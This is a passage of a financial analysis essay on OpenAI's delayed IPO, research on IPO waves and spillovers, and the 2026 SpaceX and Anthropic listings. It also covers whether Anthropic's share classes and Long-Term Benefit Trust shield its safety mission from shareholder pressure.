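OpenAI's delay seems to match the July warning better, but the timing doesn't fit well. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported on 29 June that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. By then, SpaceX's shares had fallen about a quarter from their highest close but were still well above their offer price. OpenAI may have noticed that fall, but the idea of waiting came before the slump that EMARKETER wrote about.

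OpenAI's explanation for waiting to go public changed over the summer. In August, finance chief Sarah Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if its growth held up. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, noted that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. In September, Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and said the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment first. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quoted him as calling this an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO.

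Altman may have been sincere, but valuation, growth and safety are different reasons, and a company that expected a poor price would have a strong incentive to mention safety. Altman also said in November that demand for AI shares was far greater than supply, and Anthropic's sale that week supports this. But investors might still not have paid what OpenAI wanted, because its losses were growing while Anthropic's operations were near break-even.

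OpenAI president Greg Brockman said in early November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). A listing in the first few months of that year would still fall within the period Altman gave staff in June, so the delay is smaller than it sounds. There is no evidence that OpenAI tried to sell shares to the public and failed.

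OpenAI's choice to wait counts against Elliott's claim that the company had run out of private sources of capital. With its losses widening, OpenAI could hardly have waited if that had been literally true.

### What research says about one IPO and the next

IPOs come in waves. Ibbotson and Jaffe's *“Hot Issue” Markets* (1975) found that months in which new shares rose sharply tended to follow one another. Practitioners call these periods hot markets and the quiet periods between them cold markets.

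*IPO Market Cycles* (Lowry and Schwert, 2002) found that more companies filed to go public after periods of high first-day returns. The likely reason was that banks and investors learn about the value of similar companies while an IPO is under way. If the news is good, the shares on sale jump and other companies decide to file. But the average first-day return at the time a company filed did not predict how much its own shares would rise on their first day. SpaceX's 19% first-day return was therefore a poor basis for predicting Anthropic's, even though Anthropic's turned out to be close, at 17%.

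Benveniste, Ljungqvist and colleagues (2003) found in *Evidence of Information Spillovers in the Production of Investment Banking Services* that companies consider how their contemporaries' offerings went when they set their terms and decide whether to go through with an IPO. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed before SpaceX traded, so the effect to look for is whether SpaceX's offering influenced their terms or their decisions to go ahead.

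*IPO Market Timing* (Alti, 2005) models how one IPO leads to others. When the first company in a group sells shares, investors reveal what they privately think such companies are worth. That makes later companies easier to price, so more of them list, especially if the first sold at a high price. SpaceX's sale was less informative about AI companies because its fixed price kept investors from revealing much, and they were bidding for rockets and Starlink as well as AI. Anthropic's sale should be more useful for pricing OpenAI.

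Before Anthropic published its finances, the share marketplace Augment tried to reconstruct them in a paper titled *Anthropic's S-1*. The paper drew on a competitor's prospectus, almost certainly SpaceX's, that disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract. So investors learned at least something about Anthropic's costs from SpaceX's IPO.

A new listing can also hurt similar companies. *The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found that competitors' shares tended to fall when a company in their industry completed an IPO, and to rise when one withdrew its offering. A newly listed company has fresh money to spend on competing. On 27 November, SpaceX closed at $127.44, below its offer price, while Anthropic gained more than 10%. This suggests that investors weren't treating the two as equivalent investments, though a single day is weak evidence.

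### How much one pair can show

Even a clear result from Anthropic would be weak evidence about spillovers. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that SpaceX's slump hurt later AI listings and that it made no difference. If it did hurt them, say Anthropic had a 20% chance of pricing above its range. If it didn't, the chance was 40%. After seeing Anthropic price above its range, that person should lower the probability that the slump hurt from one-half to one-third:

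0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.40) = 1/3

These percentages are made up, but more realistic ones would have the same problem. A single IPO can shift a reasonable person's opinion a little, but it can't settle the question. SpaceX's shares had also risen and fallen several times by November, so it isn't clear which signal Anthropic's investors should have followed.

The two companies weren't independent tests either, because Anthropic was SpaceX's largest computing customer. At the reported price, the rent made up about a fifth of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter.

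The contract reportedly has a 90-day notice period, so Anthropic plausibly counts it among its short-term commitments. If so, the same payments helped push Anthropic into an operating loss and SpaceX's AI segment into profit. They would then explain part of both the improvement that reassured SpaceX's shareholders in October and the cost that worried Anthropic's shareholders in November.

Anthropic's IPO makes the rent it pays SpaceX safer for now, because Anthropic has far more money to pay it. But the IPO also helps fund Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure, which Anthropic expects will replace short-term capacity at lower cost. If that goes well, Anthropic's shareholders will benefit, but SpaceX may lose its biggest AI tenant.

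The two sales also had the same lead banks, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and probably many of the same investors. Two successful sales to the same group of buyers, within six months and during the same AI boom, are weaker evidence than two sales in different markets would be.

### Would shareholders push Anthropic to take more risks?

EMARKETER also warned in July that pressure to meet quarterly earnings targets could force Anthropic, which presents AI safety as its mission, to choose between caution and the growth investors expect. Testing a model for longer, for example, delays the revenue from it.

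Anthropic's five share classes, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), mostly prevent shareholders from applying that pressure by voting out directors, as they could at most companies.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
| N | Business partners | Almost none |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
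| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and are supposed to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. The trust chooses most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the other votes, so public shareholders couldn't win a vote even if they all voted together. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the people its conduct affects.

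This answers much of EMARKETER's worry. A fund that wants Anthropic to release models faster can't replace the people who refuse. SpaceX's shareholders are almost as powerless, but Elon Musk controls that company and also owns a large part of it. Anthropic at least lets people who don't gain when its shares rise choose most of its directors.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. The trust would then be weakest when founders and employees agree, which is also when an outside check would be most useful. Many employees joined because of the safety mission, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that some might leave if it seemed to abandon that mission. But employees also own shares, so they lose money if a safety decision lowers the share price.

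Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body and not an AI safety body, and that the prospectus plays down the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The prospectus might do this simply because it was written to sell shares. Still, investors who bought after reading it could fairly say later that nobody had warned them Anthropic might give up a lot of revenue for safety.

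Fortune reported in October that the founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. After that, the trust would matter much more. Until then, protecting Anthropic's safety aims from shareholders depends on the founders, and public investors would have no votes to stop them if they became careless.

Shareholders can also influence Anthropic by selling their shares, whatever the voting rules are. Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments and money for about a third of them, so it will probably need to raise more from investors unless its revenue keeps growing quickly. A low share price would make raising money more expensive and make it harder to keep employees whose pay includes stock. This pressure grows as the commitments come due.

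There is little evidence yet of what Anthropic would do under that pressure, because it has been public for less than three weeks and its shares have mostly risen. Competition may influence it more. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus describes using AI to build better AI as central to the business, and warns that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic won't slow its development alone and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic faced the same competition as a private company, and its share structure doesn't protect it from competitors.
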